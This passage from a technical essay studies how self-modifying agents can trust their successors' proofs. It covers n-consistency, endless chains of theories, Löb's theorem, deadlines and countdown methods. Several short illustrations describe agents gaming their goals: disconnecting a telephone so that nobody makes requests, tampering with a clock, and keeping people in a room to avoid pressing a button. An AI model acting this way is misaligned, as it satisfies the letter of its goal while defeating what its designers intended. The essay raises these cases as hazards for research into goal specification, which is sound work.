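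An agent also has to be able to state this property in its own theory. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its sentences, but for any fixed $n$ it can define truth for $\Pi_n$ sentences. The following is therefore a single sentence of arithmetic, and it has $\Pi_{n+1}$ form:

$$n\mathrm{Con}(T):\quad \text{for every } \varphi \text{ in } \Pi_n,\ \text{if } \varphi \text{ is true, then } \mathrm{Con}(T+\varphi).$$

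### What each goal needs

"The vault is always shut" is a Π1 sentence, so by the third condition with $n = 0$ it needs only consistency. "Someone presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence and needs 1-consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove false Σ1 sentences. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that a machine built to press the button on finding a contradiction in PA will press it.

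"Someone presses the button infinitely often" requires no more trust than a single press. It is a Π2 sentence, and the third condition with $n = 1$ covers all Π2 sentences. If a theory proves infinitely many presses, it also proves "there is a press after day 10", "there is a press after day 1,000" and so on. Each of these is a Σ1 sentence, so if the theory is 1-consistent, they are all true, and together they imply infinitely many presses.

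"From some time on, the vault is shut forever" is a Σ2 sentence and needs 2-consistency. Anything less can go wrong. For example, a mechanical caretaker could go through all PA proofs of statements of the form "this program halts", keeping the vault shut while it runs each program. When a program halts, the caretaker opens the vault for a day and then moves on to the next proof. PA is sound, so all these programs halt, and the caretaker opens the vault infinitely often.

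Let $T$ be PA plus the false axiom "PA is not 1-consistent". According to this axiom, PA proves that some program halts although it never does. $T$ therefore proves that the caretaker gets stuck on such a program and that from then on the vault is shut for ever. This theorem is false even though $T$ is 1-consistent. That $T$ is 1-consistent follows from a version of Gödel's second theorem that Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, use: if a theory is 1-consistent, it remains so when we add the claim that it is not. (The caretaker is an illustration of their result and does not appear in the paper.)

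These requirements are for trusting a successor on every goal of a given class. A particular goal may need less. For example, if the successor proves that the vault stays shut from day 100 on, it has proved a Π1 sentence, and consistency is enough to trust it.

### Endless chains for “always”

In an endless chain, each agent's theory has to prove that the next agent's theory is $n$-consistent, for whichever $n$ the goal requires. Each agent also needs a new theory, even if the goal requires only plain consistency. Suppose instead that three theories repeat in a cycle, so that $T_0$ proves $T_1$ consistent, $T_1$ proves $T_2$ consistent, and $T_2$ proves $T_0$ consistent. Since $T_0$ proves $T_1$ consistent, it also proves that the Π1 theorems of $T_1$ are true, including "$T_2$ is consistent". By the same reasoning, $T_0$ then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

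The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list such a sequence. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, with theories that are all sound and all contain PA. The vault's guardians used a sequence of this kind.

They also found that if $(T_n)$ is a computable sequence of consistent theories containing PA, then PA does not prove the general statement "for every $n$, $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent". Fallenstein mentions that an argument based on Löb's theorem shows this for the guardians' sequence. The same kind of argument works for every such sequence.

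Suppose that PA proved the general statement, and let $\varphi$ be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent". Working in PA, assume that PA proves $\varphi$. Each $T_n$ contains PA, so it proves that $T_{n+1}$ is inconsistent. It also proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, so $T_n$ is inconsistent. This holds for every $n$, so $\varphi$ is true. We have shown in PA that if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $\varphi$, and since PA is sound, all the theories are inconsistent.

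The guardians therefore have to justify their handovers one at a time. Guardian 7 can prove that guardian 8's theory is consistent, but no proof in PA, the theory they all share, covers every handover at once.

### No endless chain for “from some time on for ever”

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, all containing EA (a weak fragment of PA), in which each theory proves the next one 2-consistent.

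Let $D$ be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories containing EA, the first theory is 2-consistent, and each theory proves that the next one is 2-consistent". The proof shows that EA plus $D$ proves its own consistency. Reason in EA plus $D$:

1. Take a sequence $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ of the kind that $D$ describes, and drop $T_0$.
2. Let $F$ be the sentence "from $T_1$ on, each theory proves that the next one is 2-consistent". This is true, and it is a Π2 sentence, because it claims that for every $n$ there is a certain proof.
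3. Since $T_0$ is 2-consistent, $T_0 + F$ is consistent.
4. $T_0$ proves that $T_1$ is 2-consistent, and $F$ covers the rest of the shortened sequence. So $T_0 + F$ proves that the shortened sequence is also of the kind that $D$ describes, and hence proves $D$.
5. $T_0 + F$ is therefore a consistent theory that contains EA and proves $D$, so EA plus $D$ is consistent.

By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency in this way is inconsistent. So EA refutes $D$, and no such sequence exists.

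Pakhomov and Walsh adapted this method from Friedman's proof of a computability theorem by John Steel. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) also keeps the tail of a descending sequence and then applies Gödel's theorem.

The third step needs 2-consistency because $F$ is a Π2 sentence. A theory that is only 1-consistent may contradict a true Π2 sentence, so the argument fails for chains with less trust. If PA proves $F$, however, any $T_0$ that contains PA also proves $F$, so plain consistency is enough for the third step. This is why even the vault's guardians cannot have a proof in PA that covers every handover.

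The theorem applies to any chain of programs in which each one writes its successor. We could list the theories of such a chain by running the programs in order, so the sequence would be computable.

### An endless chain for “eventually”

The button goal needs 1-consistency, which lies between these two cases. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent.

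Their construction stacks up layers of trust. Let $R_0$ be EA, and let $R_{k+1}$ be EA plus the axiom "$R_k$ is 1-consistent". An endless chain needs a stack that never runs out, and Pakhomov and Walsh obtain one by measuring its height with a number that does not exist. They use $\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$, the fragment of PA in which induction applies only to Σ2 conditions. The theory $T_n$ is EA plus this axiom:

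$$\varphi_n:\quad \text{some } p \text{ encodes an } \mathrm{I}\Sigma_2 \text{ proof of a false } \Sigma_1 \text{ sentence, and } R_{p-n} \text{ is 1-consistent.}$$

(If $p$ is less than $n$, we count $p-n$ as 0.) Since $\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$ is sound, there is no such $p$, and the axiom is false. But $T_n$ can rule out any particular candidate for $p$. For example, if 5 encodes an $\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$ proof of a Σ1 sentence, that sentence is true, and EA can prove it by exhibiting a number that makes it true. $T_n$ proves that $p$ is greater than $n$ by ruling out each number up to $n$ in this way.

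So $T_n$ proves that at least one layer is left. It also proves that $R_{p-n}$ is 1-consistent, and $R_{p-n}$ contains the axiom that $R_{p-(n+1)}$ is 1-consistent. We can add to $R_{p-n}$ the facts that $p$ encodes a proof and that the sentence it proves is false. Adding such simple truths preserves 1-consistency, and the resulting theory proves $\varphi_{n+1}$. So $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is 1-consistent. Each handover uses up one layer, but $p$ is larger than every ordinary number in every model of these theories, so no finite number of handovers uses up all the layers.

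Although $\varphi_n$ is false, it has no false Π2 consequences. The theory $\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$ plus "$\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$ is not 1-consistent" proves every $\varphi_n$. This theory is 1-consistent, by the same version of Gödel's theorem as in the caretaker example, so all its Π2 theorems are true. An agent that used $T_n$ would be wrong about $\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$, but if it proved that somebody presses the button, somebody would press it.

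Some liveness goals, including "eventually" and "infinitely often", can therefore survive an endless chain of successors, at least in principle.

| Goal | Form | Trust needed | Does an endless computable chain exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault is always shut | Π1 | Consistency | Yes (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay) |
| Someone presses the button at some time | Σ1 | 1-consistency | Yes (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
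| Someone presses the button infinitely often | Π2 | 1-consistency | Yes (the same chain) |
| From some time on, the vault is shut for ever | Σ2 | 2-consistency | No (Pakhomov and Walsh) |

### Do the theories have to be false?

Designers may be reluctant to give an agent false axioms, even harmless ones. They don't have to, because a construction by Łełyk and Walsh yields a chain of true theories for "eventually". The paper does not state this, but it follows from the construction.

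A simplified version resembles the guardians' sequence. Let $\chi(n)$ be the sentence "every Σ1 sentence that has a ZFC proof encoded by a number up to $n$ is true", and define

$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \big(\chi(n) \to 1\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

Assume that ZFC is 1-consistent. Then $\chi(n)$ is true for every $n$, and PA can prove any particular case by finding, for each of the finitely many Σ1 sentences, a number that makes it true. So each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is 1-consistent.

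The proof that $T_0$ is 1-consistent follows the one for the guardians' theories. In ZFC, suppose ZFC is not 1-consistent. Then some $\chi(m)$ is false, so the extra axiom of $T_m$ is true and $T_m$ is sound. This makes the extra axiom of $T_{m-1}$ true, and so on back to $T_0$. ZFC therefore proves that if $T_0$ is not 1-consistent, then ZFC is 1-consistent.

Now suppose, outside ZFC, that $T_0$ is not 1-consistent. Then "$T_0$ is not 1-consistent" is a true Σ2 sentence, and together with ZFC it proves that ZFC is 1-consistent. But ZFC plus "ZFC is not 1-consistent" is 1-consistent, and every 1-consistent theory is compatible with every true Σ2 sentence. This is a contradiction, so $T_0$ is 1-consistent.

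The other theories follow one by one, as they did for the guardians, so all the added axioms are true and the theories are sound.

The agents at the button went wrong using theories in which the same trust in the next theory depended on the guardians' condition $\psi(n)$, which is much easier to check than $\chi(n)$.

### The price of a handover

A guardian of the vault can verify its successor's theory with a routine check of one number. To verify $\chi(n)$ directly, however, an agent has to run to completion every program that ZFC proves to halt by a proof with code at most $n$. The time this takes eventually outgrows every computable function that ZFC proves total. Pakhomov and Walsh's chain requires similar work, since $T_n$ has to prove every Σ1 sentence that $\mathrm{I}\Sigma_2$ proves by a proof with code at most $n$.

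The earlier argument about agents with a limited search rules out a cleverer chain with shorter proofs. The following conclusion is an inference from that argument and does not appear in any source. Take any computable chain of 1-consistent theories that contain PA, in which each theory proves the next one 1-consistent. Suppose that the proof at step $n$ always has length at most $g(n)$, where $g$ is a computable function that PA proves total.

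We give these theories to the agents at the button and set their search limit slightly above $g(n)$, to leave room for the few extra lines about the next agent's code. As before, every agent finds its proof and waits, so every theory proves a false Σ1 sentence. This contradicts our assumption that the theories are all 1-consistent, so no such $g$ exists.

The proofs must exceed any such bound infinitely often. If they exceeded it only finitely many times, we could discard the agents up to the last exception and apply the argument to the rest of the chain. One such bound is the tower function, which PA proves total. It takes $n$ to a stack of $n$ twos, each the exponent of the one below, and its value at $n = 5$ already has nearly 20,000 digits. So at infinitely many steps $n$, the proof is longer than a tower of $n$ twos.

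The length of a proof has to include the evidence that its axioms are axioms. In Łełyk and Walsh's original construction, the program that lists the axioms of $T_n$ adds "$T_{n+1}$ is 1-consistent" only after it has confirmed all the relevant Σ1 sentences. The proof of trust then consists of little more than citing that axiom, but confirming that it is an axiom takes as long as before. Pakhomov and Walsh use "smooth" proofs, which include this evidence.

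If agents with a limited search use a 1-consistent chain, the agent that presses the button will do so because its proof of trust was too long to find.

### More trust than the goal can use

In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) had already constructed a sequence with much more trust between neighbours. Its theories are consistent, and each proves every instance of reflection for the next one, whatever the class of the sentence. In the version that Łełyk and Walsh present, $T_n$ has full reflection for $T_{n+1}$ as long as no number up to $n$ encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). If some number does, $T_n$ is just a weak theory of arithmetic.

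Visser's theories are not 1-consistent. The argument about proof length gives one reason, since the condition requires only a routine check, which keeps the proofs of trust short. An agent using these theories would have far more confidence in its successor than an agent in Pakhomov and Walsh's chain would, but its proof that somebody presses the button would be no evidence that anybody does. It could still guard the vault, because its theory is consistent. Visser writes that descending sequences like these "rest on presumption", whereas in ascending sequences we start from a theory and keep adding reflection for what we have so far.

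Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a chain of 2-consistent theories could exist if the sequence did not have to be computable. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. If the formula specifies each theory's axioms, such a chain exists, and a Π1 formula can describe it. If the formula instead specifies a program that lists the axioms, no Σ2 formula describes such a chain, as long as each theory proves that the formula gives a program for the next one. Pakhomov and Walsh rule out all endless chains, computable or not, for a stronger kind of trust, in which each theory must prove the next one sound for sentences that begin "for every set of numbers". These sentences include claims that an ordering has no infinite descent.

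All the known endless chains are artificial and depend on self-reference or similar tricks, as Walsh (2021) observes in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*. The theories that mathematicians actually use, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, appear to have no infinite descent in consistency strength. If that is right, an agent that uses only such theories can step down to a weaker theory only finitely many times, even to guard a vault. Nobody has proved this, because "natural theory" has no mathematical definition, and Walsh allows that the pattern could be an illusion caused by too few examples.

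## What does a deadline achieve, and what does it cost?

An agent with the button goal needs to trust its successor more than an agent guarding the vault does, and the proofs that supply this trust soon become enormous. Designers can avoid both problems by adding a deadline to the goal, such as having someone press the button by step 10. This makes it a safety goal, because a later press cannot meet a deadline that has passed.

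Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that requiring something good to happen eventually is a classic liveness property, but requiring it to happen within a certain time behaves much more like a safety property. Henzinger and the other computer scientists who studied deadlines wrote about programs, so the applications to the button's agents below are inferences from their work.

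### Ten agents, starting from the last

In a computable world, the new goal is the sentence

$$B(1)\ \lor\ B(2)\ \lor\ \cdots\ \lor\ B(10),$$

where $B(n)$ means "someone presses on step $n$". A program can check this sentence by simulating ten steps, so consistency is trust enough, as it was for the vault.

The button's agents went wrong by relying on theories that were consistent only because someone might always press the button on a later day. If the deadline is ten steps away and nobody presses the button in that time, PA can prove that nobody did, which contradicts the sentence.

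Number the agents from 1 to 10, and let each follow the rule "press, unless you have a proof that a later agent will press by step 10". It is easiest to start with the last agent:

- Agent 10 may wait only if it has a proof that some agent after it presses by step 10. PA refutes this, so if agent 10's theory is consistent, it has no such proof and presses.
- Agent 9 can go through the same argument if its theory proves that agent 10's theory is consistent. It concludes that agent 10 will press, and waits.
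- Agent 8 knows that agent 9 will either press or have a proof that agent 10 presses. If agent 8's theory proves that agent 9's theory is consistent, then any such proof is correct, because a program can check its conclusion. Agent 8 waits too.

Agents 7 to 1 wait for the same reason as agent 8. Agent 10 then presses, and all the earlier proofs turn out to be correct. The agents need only nine layers of trust. Agent 10 can use PA, agent 9 can use PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to agent 1.

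### A clock that keeps going

The ten agents count steps, and there is always a next step. People more often set deadlines by the clock, which assumes that the clock will reach the deadline. Suppose someone must press the button by noon, but the clock stops at 11:00 and nobody ever presses. At every point in this history, the clock could still start again and someone could still press before noon. No finite beginning of the history rules out success, so the goal is not a safety goal if we allow such histories.

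Henzinger (1991), in *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, deals with this by defining safety relative to a condition. Let $\Phi$ be the set of histories in which the clock never runs backwards and eventually passes every time. A property $P$ is a safety property relative to $\Phi$ if

$$\forall \sigma \in \Phi:\ \ \sigma \not\models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \big(\sigma_i\beta \in \Phi \Rightarrow \sigma_i\beta \not\models P\big).$$

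This is Alpern and Schneider's definition restricted to histories in $\Phi$. The history with the stopped clock is not in $\Phi$. In every history in $\Phi$, the clock passes noon, and if nobody has pressed by then, the failure is final. So the goal is a safety goal relative to $\Phi$. Henzinger points out that designers can state such a requirement in the more natural language of liveness and then prove it with the simpler methods for safety.

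Abadi and Lamport (1992), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, state deadlines differently, as a limit on the clock. The clock does not pass noon until someone has pressed the button. This is a safety property without any assumption about time, but a history with a stopped clock now satisfies it. They admit that a program seems to meet such a deadline by stopping time, which is absurd, and answer that the formula only describes what happens and does not tell the program how to bring it about. But an agent that can tamper with the clock it uses could actually stop that clock. In either version, the deadline gets the button pressed only if time goes on, and "the clock eventually passes every time" is a liveness property.

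Time can also keep advancing but never reach noon. Suppose agent 1 is in charge from 11:00 to 11:30, agent 2 for the next 15 minutes, agent 3 for seven and a half, and so on. Every agent has a successor that acts before noon, so there is no last agent to work backwards from, and all of them can put off the press as they did without a deadline. Abadi and Lamport call this behaviour "Zeno", after the philosopher's paradoxes about motion. A minimum turn length would rule it out. If every turn takes at least a second, at most 3,600 agents can take a full turn between 11:00 and noon. Abadi and Lamport ask what harm could come from pretending that nothing happens in less than $10^{-100}$ nanoseconds, but they find such minimums clumsy in some specifications. They prefer to require that time can still go on without limit after any permitted beginning.

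### Dates that move

"By step 10" sets a fixed deadline, but the deadline set by "within ten steps from now" depends on when an agent reads the instruction. For agent 1 it means by step 11. If agent 1 waits and passes the instruction on word for word, agent 2 reads it as by step 12, and agent 3 as by step 13. Each agent has ten steps left when it takes over. If they all wait, the chain misses every one of these deadlines, but no agent misses its own deadline while it is in charge.

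An agent that acts only on proof would notice that agent 1 needs a press by step 11, and that a successor aiming for step 12 may be one step too late. The endless delay happens only if agent 1 accepts a successor because their goals are worded the same. Agents can avoid this mistake by passing on the step by which the press is due instead of the number of steps left. Abadi and Lamport's timers similarly hold the time at which something is due, whereas an ordinary computer timer holds the time remaining.

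A designer could instead require that, at every step, someone press the button within the next ten steps. This is a safety goal, because ten steps without a press violate it permanently. But it also requires someone to keep pressing the button forever, at least once every ten steps or so. That is useful for a heartbeat signal but excessive for a button that only needs to be pressed once.

### Dates that nobody names

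"Someone presses by some date" means the same as "someone eventually presses." If the press comes on step 1,000,000, that step counts as the date. The words "by some date" therefore don't give the agents a last step or change the trust they need.

A secret date is a less obvious case. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes a machine that displays a number, starting with 0. On its first move it secretly chooses a whole number $n$ of any size and displays 1. It then adds 1 to the display $n$ times and stops. Anyone who can see $n$ can tell when the machine has gone on too long, but someone who sees only the display never can, because any finite count could come from a large enough $n$. The display cannot count up for ever, yet every finite initial part of that endless count is possible, so the visible behaviour does not form a safety property.

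Abadi and Lamport prevent this by requiring *finite invisible nondeterminism*, which means that what has been visible so far must leave only finitely many possibilities for what happened out of sight. In the button example, suppose agent 1 writes down a deadline as a step number, seals it in an envelope and hands the envelope down the chain. The agents can open the envelope, so for them pressing the button by the deadline is a safety goal. An onlooker who knows nothing about the deadline can never prove that the chain has missed it. If the onlooker knows that agent 1 chose a number up to 1,000, a chain that has not pressed the button by the end of step 1,000 must have failed.

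### One bound for every history

People who say "eventually" may have a deadline in mind. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, report that designers tend to read the word as "within $k$ steps, for some unknown $k$". They add an operator for "promptly, at some time" to temporal logic. A system satisfies a requirement that uses this operator if a single $k$ works for all the system's possible histories.

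Promptness differs from requiring a press in each history. Suppose a chain presses the button in every possible history, but events outside its control determine when, and the press can come arbitrarily late. The chain achieves the button goal, but no single $k$ covers all the histories, so it is not prompt. We cannot detect this by looking at one history, so promptness, like "it is always possible to press the button", falls outside Alpern and Schneider's definitions.

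Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, allow the unknown bound to differ from one run to another. Ordinary fairness requires that a program does not postpone an available step forever. Their stronger version requires each run to have a number $k$ such that the program never postpones an available step more than $k$ times in a row. Such a bound adds nothing when the goal is a single press, since a history with a press on step 40 has the bound 40. It matters when the agents must answer an endless series of requests. If they take one step to answer the first, two for the second and so on, they answer every request, but the waits grow without limit. Requiring a bound for each run rules this out.

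Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) explain in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* why designers might want a bound without specifying its value. Designers usually don't know which bound they can achieve, so they may be unable to set a fixed number.

An agent needs a stronger assumption to trust its successor when the requirement says that a deadline exists but doesn't give the number. No finite history can rule out such a deadline, because it may be longer than any wait so far. In arithmetic, the requirement has the form "there is a $b$ such that for every request $n$, someone answers request $n$ within $b$ steps". This is a Σ2 sentence, and trusting a successor on all Σ2 sentences requires 2-consistency.

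1-consistency is not enough here either. Suppose the caretaker that runs every program PA proves to halt also answers requests, and its response time increases by one step each time a program halts. The waits then grow without limit, but the 1-consistent theory that wrongly proved the caretaker would get stuck also proves that the waits stay bounded.

| Goal | Form | Trust needed for the class |
|---|---|---|
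| Someone presses by step 10 | Checkable | Consistency |
| Someone answers every request within 50 steps | Π1 | Consistency |
| Someone presses by some date | Σ1 | 1-consistency |
| Someone eventually answers every request | Π2 | 1-consistency |
| Someone answers every request within some common bound | Σ2 | 2-consistency |

An agent that wants prompt answers should therefore ask its successor to prove a specific bound on the waits, such as 50 steps. To trust that proof, the agent needs to trust only that the successor's proof system is consistent. Trusting a proof that some unspecified bound exists requires more trust than any endless computable chain of successors can pass down, by Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem.

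### Waiting until the last step

In the chain of ten, nine agents waited, so success depended on agent 10. Pressing on step 1 would have been no better, because a press counts the same at any step before the deadline.

This matters if the chain can break. Suppose the deadline is step 100 and on each step there is a 1% chance that something destroys the chain. It survives one step with probability 99%, ten steps with probability about 90%, and all 100 steps with probability

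$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the agents leave the press until the end of step 100, they will probably miss the deadline.

An agent that accounts for this risk has good reason to press at once, because it can't prove that a later agent will press, and each step of waiting lowers the chance of a press in time. The drift to the last step affects agents whose model of the world leaves the risk out and agents that gain something by waiting. Suppose waiting one step saves electricity that the agent values at more than a hundredth of a press. Then waiting is worth the 1% risk on step 1, and if the chain survives, the same is true on step 2. The agent therefore puts off pressing until the last step, even though it knows from the start that the chain probably won't survive that long. Setting an earlier deadline or giving more weight to early results limits the damage.

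### When the task takes longer than the deadline

Suppose the agents have to build a button before they can press it, and the whole task takes 12 steps. If the deadline is step 10, no history achieves the goal. Every action leads to the same failure, so the goal gives the agents no reason to start.

With a deadline of step 20, the agents can finish in time if they start by step 9. If they planned as though the task took one step, they would start far too late. To find the latest step at which they can start, they need to know in advance how long the work takes, and an estimate that is one step too low is enough to make them miss the deadline.

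Once the deadline has been missed, the goal gives the agent no guidance. If the goal was a press by step 10, then at step 11 the agent has failed whether or not it presses now, though whoever set the deadline would probably still like the button pressed. An agent with the original goal, which had no deadline, would still have a reason to press. Changing the goal to "by step 10, or failing that by step 20" does not help by itself, because any press by step 20 satisfies it. The designer also has to specify that a press by step 10 is better than a later one.

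Agents can also meet an impossible deadline in a way the designer didn't want. Abadi and Lamport describe a message queue with a minimum and a maximum delay before it sends the next message. If the maximum is shorter than the minimum, the queue can't send a waiting message in time, and the specification doesn't allow the clock to pass the deadline. If time must also keep advancing, the only histories allowed are those in which no message ever arrives, so a deadline meant to speed up the output ends up forbidding the input.

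A chain of agents could have the same problem. If the agents must serve every request within ten steps but serving one takes twelve, they can achieve the goal only if nobody makes a request. An agent that takes the goal literally might prevent people from making requests, for example by disconnecting the telephone.

### Choosing the date in advance

Agent 1 has to set the deadline at the point when it knows least. If the date is too early, its successors face an impossible task, and if it is too late, they may wait for most of the time available. Henzinger notes that a program's timing depends on many things, such as the operating system and the hardware, many of which are hidden from the programmer. Agent 1 faces a further difficulty because some of its successors do not exist yet. A faster machine does not always help, because outside events determine the pace of systems such as flight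 control.

Later agents will know more, which is a reason to let them extend the deadline. But if every agent may add ten steps whenever it sees fit, the deadline can keep moving forever, as it did when each agent counted "ten steps from now" from its own turn. A limit on the total extension prevents this, though agent 1 has to choose that limit in advance.

A very late deadline also creates a technical difficulty. Software that constructs a controller from a specification generally handles safety requirements more easily than arbitrary temporal ones, but deadlines far in the future still need special treatment. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* develops a method for them that works with a simplified version of the problem.

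### A deadline and a prohibition

Suppose the agents must also never press the button while the room is occupied. If they only have to press it eventually, they can wait while people are in the room, and the goal can still be met as long as the people may leave. If the deadline is step 10 and the room is still occupied then, agent 10 must either press the button with people inside or miss the deadline.

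The agents may become unable to meet the combined goal well before then. If the door jams on step 4 with people inside and nobody can open it before step 11, the agents cannot meet both requirements from step 4 on, although they have not yet violated either. If the room was empty on steps 1 to 3, a press on any of those steps would have satisfied both requirements, but agents that thought only about the deadline had no reason to press so soon.

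*Machine closure*, the condition that every permitted beginning can still be completed, identifies the mistake. Let $M$ be the requirement that the agents check at each step, here "nobody presses while the room is occupied", and let $L$ be the rest of the goal, here "someone presses by step 10". In Abadi and Lamport's 1988 definition, the pair is machine closed if

$$M = \overline{M \cap L},$$

where the bar again stands for the smallest closed set that contains the histories under it. They do not require $L$ to be a liveness property, so the definition also covers a deadline. The agents' pair is not machine closed, because ten steps without a press obey $M$ but have no continuation with a press by step 10. Henzinger warns that a machine that follows such a specification without looking ahead may "paint itself into a corner".

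To fix this, the agents can check $\overline{M \cap L}$ instead of $M$ at each step. This is the safety part of the whole goal, and it rules out any step after which the goal is out of reach. Henzinger proves that a goal can be split this way whatever assumption we make about time. If the agents know that a meeting will occupy the room from step 4 to step 12, the new requirement means they must press by the end of step 3, though they can still wait on steps 1 and 2. But if the meeting lasts from step 1 to step 12, no history achieves the goal, so the new requirement permits no first step.

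Machine closure requires only that a good continuation exists, not that the agents can bring it about. If the agents don't control when people come and go, and nobody presses when the room is empty on step 3, the goal can still be met, but only if people happen to be out on some later step before the deadline. In *Local Liveness for Compositional Modeling of Fair Reactive Systems*, Alur and Henzinger name machine closure as the standard condition for closed systems and *receptiveness* as the standard condition for open systems, which interact with an environment. Receptiveness means, roughly, that the system can complete every permitted beginning whatever the environment does.

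By this stricter standard, the agents should press at the first step when the room is empty, because they can't count on another. They may still fail, since people may occupy the room for all ten steps. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which requirement to relax in that case.

The designer can instead make the deadline depend on when a press is allowed. Abadi and Lamport define two timers that do this. A *volatile* timer makes an action due once it has been continuously possible for a given time, while a *persistent* timer counts the total time it has been possible, even with interruptions. They prove that, under conditions a designer can check, both kinds of deadline always leave a way for time to go on. Among other things, the program must permit each timed action whenever that action is possible, no two timed actions may happen in the same step, and no action's minimum delay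 may exceed its maximum delay.

If the agents must press within ten empty steps, counted by a persistent timer, then no press is due during a meeting and the clash disappears. With a volatile timer, someone who looks into the room every nine steps restarts the count each time, so the press may never fall due. With either timer, the agents never have to press if people stay in the room forever, so an agent that would rather not press could try to keep them there.

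## What do bounded horizons and countdowns achieve, and what do they cost?

A deadline limits one act and leaves an agent's other goals unchanged. With a *bounded horizon* of $H$ steps, nothing after step $H$ counts towards any goal. The two are equivalent for a single press of the button, but not for guarding the vault, because a guardian with a horizon of 100 days can open the door on day 101 without failing at any of its goals.

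Designers can also limit the number of handovers. This doesn't set an end date, because each agent may hold its post for a day or a year. Both kinds of limit give the chain an end, and in some versions nobody has to know in advance where the end is.

### Seven handovers and then none

The simplest chain with a limit on handovers uses theories with layers of reflection. Fallenstein and Soares let $T_0$ be ZFC, and form $T_{n+1}$ by adding to $T_n$, for every formula $\varphi$, the axiom

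$$\forall k:\ \Box_{T_n}\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k).$$

Here a higher index means a stronger theory, and the index goes down along the chain. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", an infinite set so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

Suppose the first agent uses $T_7$ and considers a successor that uses $T_6$. From the axioms that $T_7$ adds to $T_6$, the first agent can infer that whatever $T_6$ proves is true. This is the step that the Löbian obstacle blocked, so the first agent can now accept the successor. The second agent accepts a successor that uses $T_5$ in the same way, and so on down to $T_0$.

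The agent with $T_0$ has no axiom about the truth of anyone's proofs, so it can't use this argument to justify another rewrite, or even keeping its present code. Fallenstein and Soares don't find the solution "particularly satisfactory", but they think it may lead to something better.

While these handovers last, the first agent can rely on its successor for any goal that the theories can express, because the axioms cover every formula. One such goal is "from some time on, the vault is shut for ever". No endless computable chain can pass that goal down with the trust it needs.

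The chain also gets the button pressed. If the fallback is to press, the agents with $T_7$ to $T_1$ may each leave the pressing to the next agent. The agent with $T_0$ then has to press, like the earlier agent that used plain ZFC.

Each handover also reduces what the agent in charge can prove. $T_7$ proves that $T_6$ is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem $T_6$ can't prove this itself. Suppose a machine beside the vault searches for a contradiction in $T_6$ and will open the door if it finds one. The first agent, using $T_7$, can prove that the machine is harmless, but its successor, using $T_6$, can't and may have to disconnect it unnecessarily. Starting with a thousand layers postpones the end of the chain but doesn't prevent these losses.

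### A number that falls with every deferral

The index of the theories works as a countdown, and countdowns are the general method for proving liveness. An ordering is *well-founded* if no sequence in it decreases forever. The counting numbers are well-founded, since a decreasing sequence that starts at 10 can take at most ten steps, but the positive fractions are not, since 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on decreases forever.

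To prove that someone presses the button, we give each state $s$ a value $r(s)$ in a well-founded ordering and show that, at every step $n$ before the first press,

$$B(n)\ \lor\ r(s_{n+1}) < r(s_n).$$

At each of these steps, either someone presses or the value falls. The value cannot fall forever, so someone must eventually press.

Manna and Pnueli used this method for programs with several processes. In their rule, one process at each point is "helpful", meaning that its next step lowers the value or reaches the goal. The other processes need not lower the value, but they can't raise it. A fairness assumption ensures that the helpful process gets its turn. In their 1982 work on liveness proofs, Susan Owicki and Leslie Lamport drew such arguments as diagrams whose arrows lead from each condition to those that may follow it and never lead back.

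In the chain, agent 1 could start with the number 10. An agent that doesn't press must hand its successor a smaller number, and an agent that holds 0 must press. If agents may not press while people are in the room, the number can stay the same on those steps, but then a press is guaranteed only if the room is empty often enough.

The countdown also reduces how much an agent must trust its successor. "Until someone presses, the number falls at every step" is a safety goal, because a single step without a fall violates it permanently. An agent therefore only needs to trust that its successor's theory is consistent. The agent can then prove for itself that the number cannot fall for ever, and conclude that someone will press. This is an inference from the proof method, which was designed for programs, not for agents that judge each other's proofs.

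With this goal, the agents could even use the vault guardians' endless sequence of theories, where proofs of trust are short. They would still press, because an agent that holds 0 cannot prove that the number will keep falling if it waits.

### A countdown that starts at infinity

A countdown from 10, like a deadline, runs out too early if the task turns out to take 12 steps. Counting down from an infinite ordinal can avoid this. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$, comes after all the counting numbers. No number is immediately below it, so any step down from $\omega$ lands on a counting number, and the agent can choose which.

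Suppose agent 1 has to get a button built before anyone can press it, and doesn't know how long this will take. It starts with a countdown of $\omega$, spends its turn finding out that the work needs 12 more handovers, and passes on the number 12. If the work had needed 5,000, it would have passed on 5,000. Every run ends, because the countdown is finite after the first handover, but no single number limits the length of all possible runs.

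Larger ordinals leave more decisions until later:

| Countdown starts at | What the agents can settle along the way |
|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing; there are at most 12 deferrals |
| $\omega$ | One number, at the first deferral |
| $\omega + 3$ | One number, after up to three deferrals spent finding out |
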